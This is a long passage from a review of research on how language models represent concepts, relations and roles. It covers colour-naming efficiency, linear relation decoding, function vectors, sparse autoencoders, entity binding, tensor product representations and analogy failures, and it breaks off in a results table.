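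In *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2024) extend the argument from vocabularies to individual learners and report that optimal compression may account for people's behaviour in three classic concept-learning experiments. Personal pronouns and words for household objects also support the colour framework. These results are direct evidence against the idea that human categories are inefficient. They do not show that the categories in the 1970s data are optimal, because colours vary along only three dimensions and researchers know much more about how people perceive colours than about how they perceive furniture.

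Neural networks can develop efficient colour words without human examples. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed codes that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This result depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols. A limited set of symbols restricts how much detail the networks can exchange, which pushes them to compress in a way that prediction alone does not.

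In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tested 39 language models on the survey's 330 colour chips. They presented each colour as red, green and blue values, or as an image if the model could process one. The models had to choose from a fixed list of English colour words. Many used simpler colour-naming systems than English speakers do. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to the English system, but Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than Gemma, did not. In Olmo 2 32B, most of the improvement came during instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to follow requests.

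A model could do well on this task by repeating what its training text says about colours. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave four models invented words, such as "Tovo", that were initially assigned to colours at random. In each round, a model received a few dozen examples and labelled all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The naming systems that survive this process are those that a learner tends to reconstruct from limited evidence. Psychologists had run a similar experiment with people, in which random vocabularies became regular over thirteen rounds and came to resemble those of real languages.

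The models' vocabularies also became more regular and approached the bottleneck limit after about four rounds. Only Gemini reached the full range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models settled on simple systems. Efficiency fell significantly when the researchers shifted Gemini's colour categories around the colour wheel, so the original boundaries were particularly well placed. The same test was less conclusive for the other models. Gemini's vocabularies were also more efficient than those of the human participants, so a model can outdo people even in a human colour space, although both were near the limit.

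Using invented words does not fully rule out the influence of training data. The prompts never mentioned colour, but a model may recognise three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour code. Imel and Zaslavsky also ran a smaller experiment with circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini struggled when the circles were given as pairs of numbers. They suggest this is because no text online connects such numbers to what the circles look like. Gemini did develop compact categories when given images, though they have not tested how efficient these categories are. All these experiments concern the words a model chooses, so they do not show whether its activations compress colours in the same way.

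### Why the findings on performance differ

Across 13 instruction-tuned models, Shani and colleagues found no significant relation between L and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). Gemma 2 9B had the worst L and the highest MMLU score. Shani and colleagues conclude that efficient compression of concepts does not predict how capable a model is, whereas Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between optimality and benchmark scores.

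The two measures have little in common beyond the word "compression". Optimality compares what a model's activations retain about running text with how well they predict the text that follows. L measures how tightly the vectors for a thousand words cluster and does not include prediction. It therefore penalises the distance between the vectors for "robin" and "penguin" even if a model needs that distance to predict what each bird does next. A model could discard useless detail from a restaurant story and still keep the vectors for individual birds far apart.

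The smaller study could also have missed a real effect. With 13 models, even a correlation of 0.52 would not be significant at the usual threshold, and the 95 percent confidence interval around −0.20 runs from roughly −0.68 to 0.39. Since a lower L is better, the negative correlation weakly agrees with the result of Conklin and colleagues. The evidence is consistent with a moderate link between performance and compression for prediction, though the cause is unknown. Whether performance is also linked to tight word clusters remains undecided.

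### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

Intrinsic dimension is another measure of compression, and it requires neither a target nor human categories. It is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points. A curled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. If a layer has 4,096 units and its activations have an intrinsic dimension of 20, the network is using a small part of the available space.

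Many estimators of dimension use the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d, so a radius that takes in twice as many neighbours must be 2^(1/d) times as large. This ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane, and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Researchers can estimate d by measuring the ratio around many points.

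*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dimension of the activations rises over the early layers and then falls towards the last, peaking at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested. Those models have between 768 and 2,048 units per layer, so the activations occupy 1 to 3 percent of the available dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions of 5 to 38 for models with up to 4,096 units. In Llama models, a lower dimension in the last layer went with better accuracy, but the paper describes last-layer dimension as only a weak proxy for how well a model generalises. Other researchers have called the high-dimensional middle layers an "abstraction phase", in which the model combines information from the text before narrowing it down to a prediction.

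These estimates depend heavily on the choice of words. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 examples of each. The sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions, and the estimated dimension was much higher for nouns in nearly every layer. With 25 words of each type and 400 examples per word, the estimate was higher for prepositions.

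The reversal comes from which neighbours the estimator includes. Activations for the same word tend to cluster together, and Osman and colleagues used neighbours up to the 128th. The 43 prepositions have on average more than 200 examples each, so most of a preposition's neighbours are the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. There are 2,600 nouns with about four examples each, so most neighbours are other nouns and the estimate describes the vocabulary. The switch begins when the number of different words reaches N/k, where N is the number of examples and k is the rank of the furthest neighbour, or 78 words for 10,000 examples and 128 neighbours. The formula has no adjustable parameters and matched the measurements at every scale they tried.

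The layers are compared on the same words, so vocabulary size cannot explain all of the rise and fall across them. The absolute numbers are less certain. Osman and colleagues also cite a finding that common estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's activations. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) examines this finding.

The check on the clusters is more informative about schemas than the dimension itself. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, almost all the nearest neighbours of a noun's activation were other examples of the same noun, even though the preceding sentences differed. The share fell only in the last layers, to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied vocabularies. For most of the network, then, the distance between activations mainly reflects which word is present. If names behave like nouns, the difference between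 Maria as payer and Maria as payee would be a small shift within the cluster for "Maria", and a measure based on overall distances could easily miss it.

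## Concepts and relations as directions inside language models

A network can still use a small shift inside a cluster if the shift points the same way for every word. If being the payer moved the vectors for "Maria", "Tom" and every other name in the same direction, the network could recognise any payer, even though each name's vector stayed close to those of its other occurrences. Researchers have looked for such directions since 2013, first in tables of word vectors and later in the activations of language models.

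### Word arithmetic

The best-known example comes from Word2Vec, the older method that came close to recent language models in Shani and colleagues' comparison with human categories. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that its vectors could solve analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen".

This works if the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", which would mean that the vectors encode gender separately from rank. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure the agreement with an abstraction score, the cosine of the angle between the two steps:

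α = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), where u = king − queen and v = man − woman

A score of 1 means the steps are parallel, and a score of 0 means they are perpendicular. In simple networks, the score at the end of training depends on the structure of both the inputs and the targets.

Suppose "man" is at (4, 0), "woman" at (4, 1), "king" at (4, 4) and "queen" at (3, 6). The step from "queen" to "king" is (1, −2) and the step from "woman" to "man" is (0, −1), so their cosine similarity is about 0.89. Computing "king" − "man" + "woman" gives the point (4, 5), which is 1 away from "king" and about 1.41 away from "queen". The analogy fails because the nearest word is "king".

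The standard test hid such failures because it excluded the three input words from the possible answers. The linguist Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that without this rule the nearest word was usually one of the inputs. The rule inflated the success rate because a method could often succeed by returning a close neighbour of the starting word and ignoring the other two inputs, which works well for pairs like "apple" and "apples". The steps can still have something in common, since those in the example are nearly parallel. But the arithmetic worked for only some relations, and *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) recounts a long debate about why.

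### One linear map per relation

A language model can store many facts about one subject. By the middle layers, the representation at the end of "Miles Davis" contains his instrument and his birthplace, among other things, and a fixed step cannot pick out one of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible description. They asked whether the rest of the network's computation, from the subject's representation s to the final representation o that yields the next word, is close to

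o ≈ βWs + b

W is a table of weights that selects and rearranges parts of s, b is a constant vector, and β is a number that corrects the scale. The same W and b must work for every subject of a relation, such as every musician for "plays the instrument" or every country for "has the capital". To find W, Hernandez and colleagues took eight examples, calculated how a tiny change in each entry of s would change each entry of o, and averaged the results. The map therefore comes from the model's own computation rather than from a trained probe.

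They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, using only facts the model got right. For almost half the relations, the map matched the model's answer for more than 60 percent of subjects. A version that could only add a fixed step, as in word arithmetic, did worse. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched the model's answer more than 6 percent of the time, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The model evidently retrieves those names in some other way.

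The map also predicts how to change an answer. To make the model complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues took the final representation o′ that the model computes for a guitarist, and changed the representation of Davis to

s + W⁺(o′ − o)

where W⁺ approximately reverses W. For nearly all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's answers. The part of the representation that W reads is therefore one that the model uses.

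In another experiment, they gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital again. The model's top answer was correct 2 percent of the time. Applying the map to the last mention of "England" gave the true answer 54 percent of the time, so GPT-J still had information that it didn't use.

### What the maps contain

Later work makes these maps look less like general knowledge of a relation. Merullo and colleagues counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training data of three models. The edits worked better for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred more often (r = 0.82 across relations in the OLMo models). In OLMo-7B, they worked almost perfectly once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average, whether the model reached that number early or late in training.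 GPT-J needed about 2,000 co-occurrences and the smaller OLMo-1B about 4,000. The maps work best for facts the model has seen many times, whereas a schema should help most with new cases.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. The map from an occupation to the gender people associate with it also predicted the gender they associate with a personal characteristic, and did so better than the map made for characteristics. The maps for the inside and outside colour of a fruit performed about equally on either task. They conclude that a map extracts a broad property of the subject, such as its gender or country, rather than a specific relation. Some overlaps occur only because answers are scored on their first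 token. For example, a map that gives the first letter of a word also appears to work for superlatives, because "tall" and "tallest" begin alike.

This overlap makes the maps easy to compress. Christ and colleagues replaced 47 maps, which take about 788 million numbers to store separately, with a shared structure of less than a million numbers that decoded the facts more accurately. The structure did less well on subjects outside its training data. On a larger set of 79 relations, it was right for 42 percent of new subjects, compared with 30 percent for always guessing a relation's most common answer. Except in arithmetic, it could produce maps for new relations only if they were nearly interchangeable with ones it had trained on. After training on some arithmetic relations, such as "plus 6" and "times 9", it produced maps for others that were right 96 percent of the time on average, presumably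 because these relations form a regular series.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. In OLMo 3 7B, a single linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5 percent of countries and their capitals, but for only 7.5 percent of people and their fathers. To explain the difference, they estimated which words a subject's representation favours after the neutral phrase "is known for". A linear map tended to reproduce the model's answers better for relations where those answers, right or wrong, ranked high among the favoured words (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models). Co-occurrence in the training data was a weaker predictor, at 0.46. On this evidence, "capital" is more linear than "father" mainly because the model associates France with Paris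 more strongly than it associates most people with their fathers.

But the maps do partly separate the relation from the subject. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and combined the constant b from the capital map with the term Ws from the largest-city map. This combination produced the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the intact capital map did, while b alone produced none. So b specifies the relation and Ws supplies the country. The reverse combination produced the correct largest city for 8 countries, compared with 12 for the intact largest-city map.

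Linearity also varies among relations between a whole sentence and its properties. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the representation of a sentence alone to predict how a model would answer a question about it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the relations for tense and truthfulness were largely linear. Results for the sentence's language and subjectivity were weaker or differed between the models, and rewording a question could change them.

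A linear map can only extract information that the subject's representation already contains, so it cannot supply the capital of an invented country. The restaurant schema is more useful here because it lets someone who enters an unfamiliar restaurant still expect a menu and a bill.

### Vectors that trigger a task

Language models can also pick up a relation from examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model continues with "small". Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector for such tasks. They averaged the output of each attention head at the end of many antonym prompts, then inserted these averages into prompts with scrambled examples to find which heads did most to restore the right answers. The function vector is the sum of those heads' averages. When they added it to the residual stream in a new text without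 examples, the model tended to produce an antonym there.

Antonyms show how function vectors differ from word arithmetic. If a fixed step leads from "big" to "small", repeating it from "small" leads further from "big". A function vector can work in both directions because later layers combine it with the word at hand. Todd and colleagues found that only part of its effect resembles a step between words. Adding the vector in late layers had almost no effect, though a vector that merely favoured certain output words should still work there. They concluded that the vector refers to a function that other parts of the network carry out.

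In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported that switching off the attention heads behind function vectors harms learning from examples more than switching off heads that copy earlier patterns, so ordinary prompts also rely on the function-vector heads. The same year, Gustaw Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change with the format of the prompt, for instance when an open question becomes multiple-choice. They located other heads whose vectors for "antonym" stayed similar across formats, but found no such stable vectors for "previous" and "next". A function vector therefore encodes the relation and some of the prompt's surface form, which a schema would leave out.

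### Animal, bird, robin

Concepts also stand in relations to one another. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. Kiho Park and colleagues (2025) proposed a geometry for such hierarchies, in which a more specific concept adds a component at right angles to the general one:

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

Researchers have proposed that moving from "mammal" to "bird" in a model's representation should change the kind of animal without changing how strongly "animal" is represented. They also proposed that alternatives at one level, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simple shape like a triangle. They reported evidence for both patterns in Gemma and Llama models, using nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

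Right angles of this kind can appear without any learned meaning. For example, four animals could have the vectors robin (1, 0, 0, 0), owl (0, 1, 0, 0), dog (0, 0, 1, 0) and trout (0, 0, 0, 1), which make every pair equally unrelated. If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), whose dot product with "animal" is zero, so the two are perpendicular, as the theory predicts. The difference between "robin" and "bird" is also perpendicular to "bird". But an arbitrary category of owls and trout gives the same result, since its difference from "animal" is (−¼, ¼, −¼, ¼), which is also perpendicular to "animal".

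Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so they come close to this example. Satvik Golechha and colleagues raised this objection to the proposal and reported that the patterns also appear for groups of words that do not form a real hierarchy. The geometry may still describe something models learn. To show that it does, researchers would have to find that real categories fit better than shuffled ones, or that adding the difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors changes the model's output as the theory predicts.

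### Dictionaries of features

All these methods begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders, the second networks that Bereska and colleagues used to measure superposition, look for directions without such a list. The autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the language model and calculates

f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Df + d

The list f has many more entries than x, often by a factor of ten or more. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. The second line adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild x. Training adjusts A, D and the constants a and d to minimise

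|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes feature activity, so most features stay at zero. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The autoencoder could reproduce x using the first two directions with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or the third alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favors the third direction alone. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most and label the feature.

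In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When they fixed the feature at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The feature thus encodes the topic without the language or medium, and it affects what the model writes.

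In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool that predicts the output of a network component instead of copying its input. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for antonyms were active in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave a synonym in each language. Howe and Wingate found that models can learn one concept separately in each format, but this large model used at least partly shared representations for a common word in widely used languages.

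The arrangement of the features may contain further structure. Yuxiao Li and colleagues (2025) found parallelograms among them like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. These became clearer after the researchers removed directions that encode distracting properties such as word length. Features that are often active in the same texts, such as those for code and mathematics, also lay near one another. Similarly, the weights in Rumelhart and colleagues' room network encoded that ovens and refrigerators go together but not how they are related.

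### Reasons to doubt the dictionaries

A feature depends on the autoencoder as well as on the language model. In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, so a feature for payment might become one for restaurant bills and another for rent. Neither dictionary is obviously correct, and researchers testing whether a model has a general concept of payment could get a different answer from each.

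The penalty on activity also discourages the autoencoder from representing hierarchies with separate features. Suppose the model represents a robin by adding an animal direction and a perpendicular bird direction, each of length 1. The penalty would be 2λ for two separate features but only about 1.41λ for a single feature along their sum. The autoencoder therefore tends to merge the two directions into one feature for birds, and its "animal" feature doesn't activate when the model reads about a robin. David Chanin and colleagues found this effect, which they call absorption, in features for the first letter of a word. As a result, a general concept can be missing from the autoencoder's dictionary even though the model represents it.

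The copy x̂ is also imperfect. When researchers substitute it for x, the language model predicts text less well, so the dictionary has lost information the model uses. Small errors could matter a lot for roles if the difference between a payer and a payee is only a slight shift in x.

Labels may also make features seem more meaningful than they are. They usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and weaker activations often fit the label less well. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights and found that automatic ratings of the features' interpretability were similar to those for trained models. An autoencoder can pick up structure in the text itself, even through a random network. Interventions like those of Templeton and Lindsey are therefore much better evidence than a list of plausible labels.

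### One concept in many questions

The strongest causal test so far, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), finds directions differently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the calculation of Hernandez and colleagues to language models in general instead of to one relation. They measured how a small change in an activation affects the words the model produces now or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand varied texts. This gives a vector for each vocabulary token at each layer. Moving the activation along that vector makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point.

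They then swapped the vectors for "France" and "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. If the model uses one general representation of the country, the same swap should change every answer to the one for China, and in this example it did. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping vectors produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

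The model also uses these vectors in intermediate steps that it never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, but swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Such swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the vector for "ant" contains some "6". When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

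These results add to the work on sparse autoencoders by showing that one vector serves as input to several operations. A linear map for capitals uses the country's representation for a single purpose. Here the researchers made the same change each time and varied the question, so the country's representation must be fairly independent of how the model will use it. The success rate was 40 to 53 percent, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its vector.

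The model uses these vectors for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore uses information about the language in at least two ways, only one of which depends on the "Spanish" vector. A model might likewise continue a restaurant story correctly through processes that these vectors don't reveal.

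The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "waiter", so it can't be applied to the whole arrangement in which a customer orders from a waiter, eats and then pays. Directions for the separate parts would not be enough to represent that arrangement. If a network only adds up its directions for Maria, Tom, payer and payee, it gets the same sum for "Maria paid Tom" and "Tom paid Maria". A direction can show that a network has a concept or relation it can reuse in new contexts, but a schema also has to represent who or what fills each role and how the roles are related.

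## How language models handle roles, rules and analogies

In Li and Webb's small transformers, some attention heads turn words into roles. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had already found similar heads in a full-sized language model, Llama 3 70B, and described them in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model had learned from ordinary text, with no special training on patterns such as ABA, in which the first word fills role A and must appear again in third place. After two examples of ABA or ABB made from randomly chosen English tokens, it completed a third correctly 95 percent of the time.

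### From word to role and back

After the prompt "cup hat cup, pen key pen, sock leaf", the next word should be "sock". Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads, acting one after another, produce this answer.

In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads find the role of the last word in each example. At the second "cup", such a head compares the word with the ones before it and finds that it matches the first. An attention head passes on a value from the position it attends to. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that this value contains the position of the match but not the word, so the second "cup" and the second "pen" get the same mark, which amounts to "repeats the first word", or role A.

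Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the next role. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last word of each finished example and copy its role mark, in this case A. Retrieval heads in the late layers then retrieve the word in role A of the unfinished example, "sock", as the output. If the examples had been "cup hat hat, pen key key", the model would predict role B and retrieve "leaf".

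To test this, Yang and colleagues copied activations between prompts in which the word and the role come apart. A suitable partner for the prompt above is "hat cup cup, key pen pen, leaf sock", which follows ABB. In both prompts the examples end in "cup" and "pen", and in both the right answer is "sock". Activations that contained only words would therefore make no difference when copied from one to the other. If they contain roles, the ABA prompt receives role B, and the model should move towards "leaf". Yang and colleagues measured this movement as

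s = [ℓ\*(leaf) − ℓ\*(sock)] − [ℓ(leaf) − ℓ(sock)]

where ℓ is the score the model gives a word before it converts scores to probabilities, and ℓ\* is the score after the copying. The score s was high in early layers at the last word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts. To find the retrieval heads, they used two ABA prompts that differ only in the order of the last two words, so that the role stays the same while the word changes. This time the effect came in later layers. These measurements used only 20 prompts at a time, but few heads had high scores, and they appeared where the account places them.

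The attention patterns, averaged over 1,378 prompts for each rule, also fit. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the last word of an example to the first word under ABA and to the second under ABB, more sharply in the second example than in the first. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads one by one, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the low-scoring heads from the same layers to get the same result.

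The heads' representations of roles are not fully independent of the words that fill them. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the same word played different roles and different words played the same role. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat more similar when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this remaining dependence on the word could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some contents than others.

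The symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that produce function vectors, which can trigger a task such as giving antonyms. Across heads, the symbolic induction score and the function vector score correlated at 0.82. Yang and colleagues calculated both scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so it remains open whether the heads that produce function vectors for antonyms also predict roles. The symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the score for ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

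Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces the same three stages in three model families. The stages were operating well before the models had enough examples to answer accurately, and the causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Copying in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent on prompts with one example, and from 1 to 56 percent on prompts with none. With few examples, the models resemble Gick and Holyoak's readers before the hint, because they have a mechanism that could solve the problem but barely use it.

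### Keeping Ana's cup apart from Ben's key

Ordinary text also requires a model to track which facts go with which person or thing. Asked what Ana has after reading "Ana has the cup, Ben has the key", the model should answer "the cup", even though the text also mentions the key. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models solve it by tagging. They described the activation at each name and object as a sum:

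z(Ana) = f(Ana) + b₁, z(cup) = g(cup) + c₁

z(Ben) = f(Ben) + b₂, z(key) = g(key) + c₂

Here f and g stand for the content, and b and c are binding vectors, which depend only on whether the item belongs to the first or second pair. To answer a question about Ana, the model selects the object whose binding vector corresponds to hers.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags. They estimated the difference b₂ − b₁ from many other texts, added it to one name's activation and subtracted it from the other's. Ana still had the cup in the text, but the models now tended to answer as if she had the key. When the researchers also swapped the objects' tags, the original answers came back. The double swap is better evidence because any damage to the activations might produce a wrong answer, but further damage would be unlikely to correct it.

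A tag of this kind carries less information than a role. It connects Ana with the cup, but "Ana lost the cup" would need the same connection, so something else in the network has to represent whether she owns the cup, wants it or has lost it.

Tagging also becomes less reliable as the list grows. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that models mainly retrieve a bound item by its position in the list, but have trouble telling the middle positions of a long list apart. The models then rely more on the particular words involved. In a restaurant story, position may be enough to keep two guests' orders apart, but with twelve guests, the model's answer about the sixth could depend partly on that guest's name, which a schema should leave out.

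### An equation for who did what

In 1987, Smolensky, who had earlier proposed harmony theory, suggested a more general way to bind fillers to roles. He gave each filler and each role its own vector, then multiplied every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector to get a table of numbers, written f ⊗ r. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives a tensor product representation of the whole structure.

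Suppose Maria is (3, 1) and Tom is (1, 2), while payer is (1, 0) and payee is (0, 1). The two sentences about them then have different representations:

| Sentence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Maria paid Tom | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Tom paid Maria | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

Multiplying a table by the payer vector gives its left column, which is (3, 1), or Maria, for the first sentence and (1, 2), or Tom, for the second. With less simple role vectors, each column mixes the fillers, but one can still recover every filler exactly as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

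McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at representations of this form without anyone designing them to. Smolensky is one of the authors. Their equation is

z ≈ W Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ + b

where W and b reshape the table into a vector of the size the network uses. They chose a list of roles, fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to the network's activations, and then put the equation's output in place of those activations. If the network still gives the right answer, the equation has captured what the rest of the network needs.

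The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the replacement gave the whole correct output at least 97 percent of the time on average for every network design and task. Giving all letters the same role worked badly. Defining a letter's role by the letters on either side of it also did worse, even though this scheme had 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so the number of parameters alone does not explain success. A single shared role was enough for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, so the small networks seem to keep order only when the task needs it.

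They then gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced its activations for the variable part of each input, at every token and layer, but left those for fixed text, such as the instructions, unchanged. On every task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective that describes the object", and each token's activation had to include the tokens before it as well as the token itself.

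Researchers also used the equation to edit a sentence inside the model. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" as a description of the object and added the term for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model, whose task was to put the sentence into the present tense, then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective succeeded 98 percent of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90 percent. Editing only the activation at a word was usually enough to change the word, but changing a role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the activations at the tokens that followed. This model therefore seems to store words locally and spread their roles over the sentence.

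The "closed form" is narrower than a single formula for a language model, because McCoy and colleagues fitted its constants separately for each layer and task. They also generated the inputs from templates and supplied the roles themselves. The equation describes the finished representation, not how the network computes it. A good fit can't establish that the network uses every role in the equation, because an equation with more roles can also fit a representation that uses fewer. The edits are stronger evidence than the fit, since they show that altering the part of the representation assigned to one role has the effect of changing that role.

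A model might instead learn a separate code for every combination, such as "polite, describing the subject". To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when they fitted the equation. If the codes had nothing in common, the equation would place the unfamiliar items correctly only by chance, which is one time in six for three items. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS as one of the exceptions.

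But the language model's training data already included such combinations, so the experiment tests how regularly the model encodes them, not whether it could handle a new one. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail on new combinations. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. The researchers suggest that a network may have a well-organised code for the combinations it was trained on but no suitable code for others. If so, a model could pass the test for separating roles from fillers and still fail on new combinations.

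Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the same equation to explain why word arithmetic and linear probes work at all. If two sentences differ only in the subject, all the other terms cancel, and the difference between their vectors is

W [ (f_chef − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject ]

up to the way one writes the table as a list. This step is the same whatever the verb and object are, which produces the parallel steps that researchers find. A linear probe for the subject, in turn, performs the multiplication that recovers the filler of that role. Steps calculated from the equation solved analogies between sentences at least as well as steps taken from the networks' own vectors, and Zhang and McCoy did not use the rule that had inflated the early results with "king" and "queen". The equation accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in models built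 to represent whole sentences, but for the language models the guaranteed figure was only 60 percent. Much of what a language model holds at the end of even a simple sentence may therefore be something other than who did what to whom.

### Finding a relation and applying it

An analogy requires a model to take a relation from one case and use it in another. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The simplest items look like "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts when asked directly, and dropped those it could solve without seeing "Jane Austen", since it might simply associate *1984* with Orwell. For each model, they then compared 500 analogies it solved with 500 it didn't.

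To see what the activations contained, the researchers copied them into a different prompt that led the model to describe them in words. The descriptions of "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" included suitable facts whether or not the model solved the analogy. The relation, "author of", appeared much less often when the model failed. Many failures therefore seem to begin with the model not extracting the relation.

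Lee and colleagues used two interventions to separate this problem from that of applying the relation. They first replaced the opening pair of a failed analogy with the opening pair of a solved analogy that had the same relation. In the cases that still failed, they copied the activation of the second item ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", to help the relation reach the new pair.

| Share of failures repaired | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 2 13B |
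|---|---|---|---|
| By a new opening pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By copying, among the remaining failures | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
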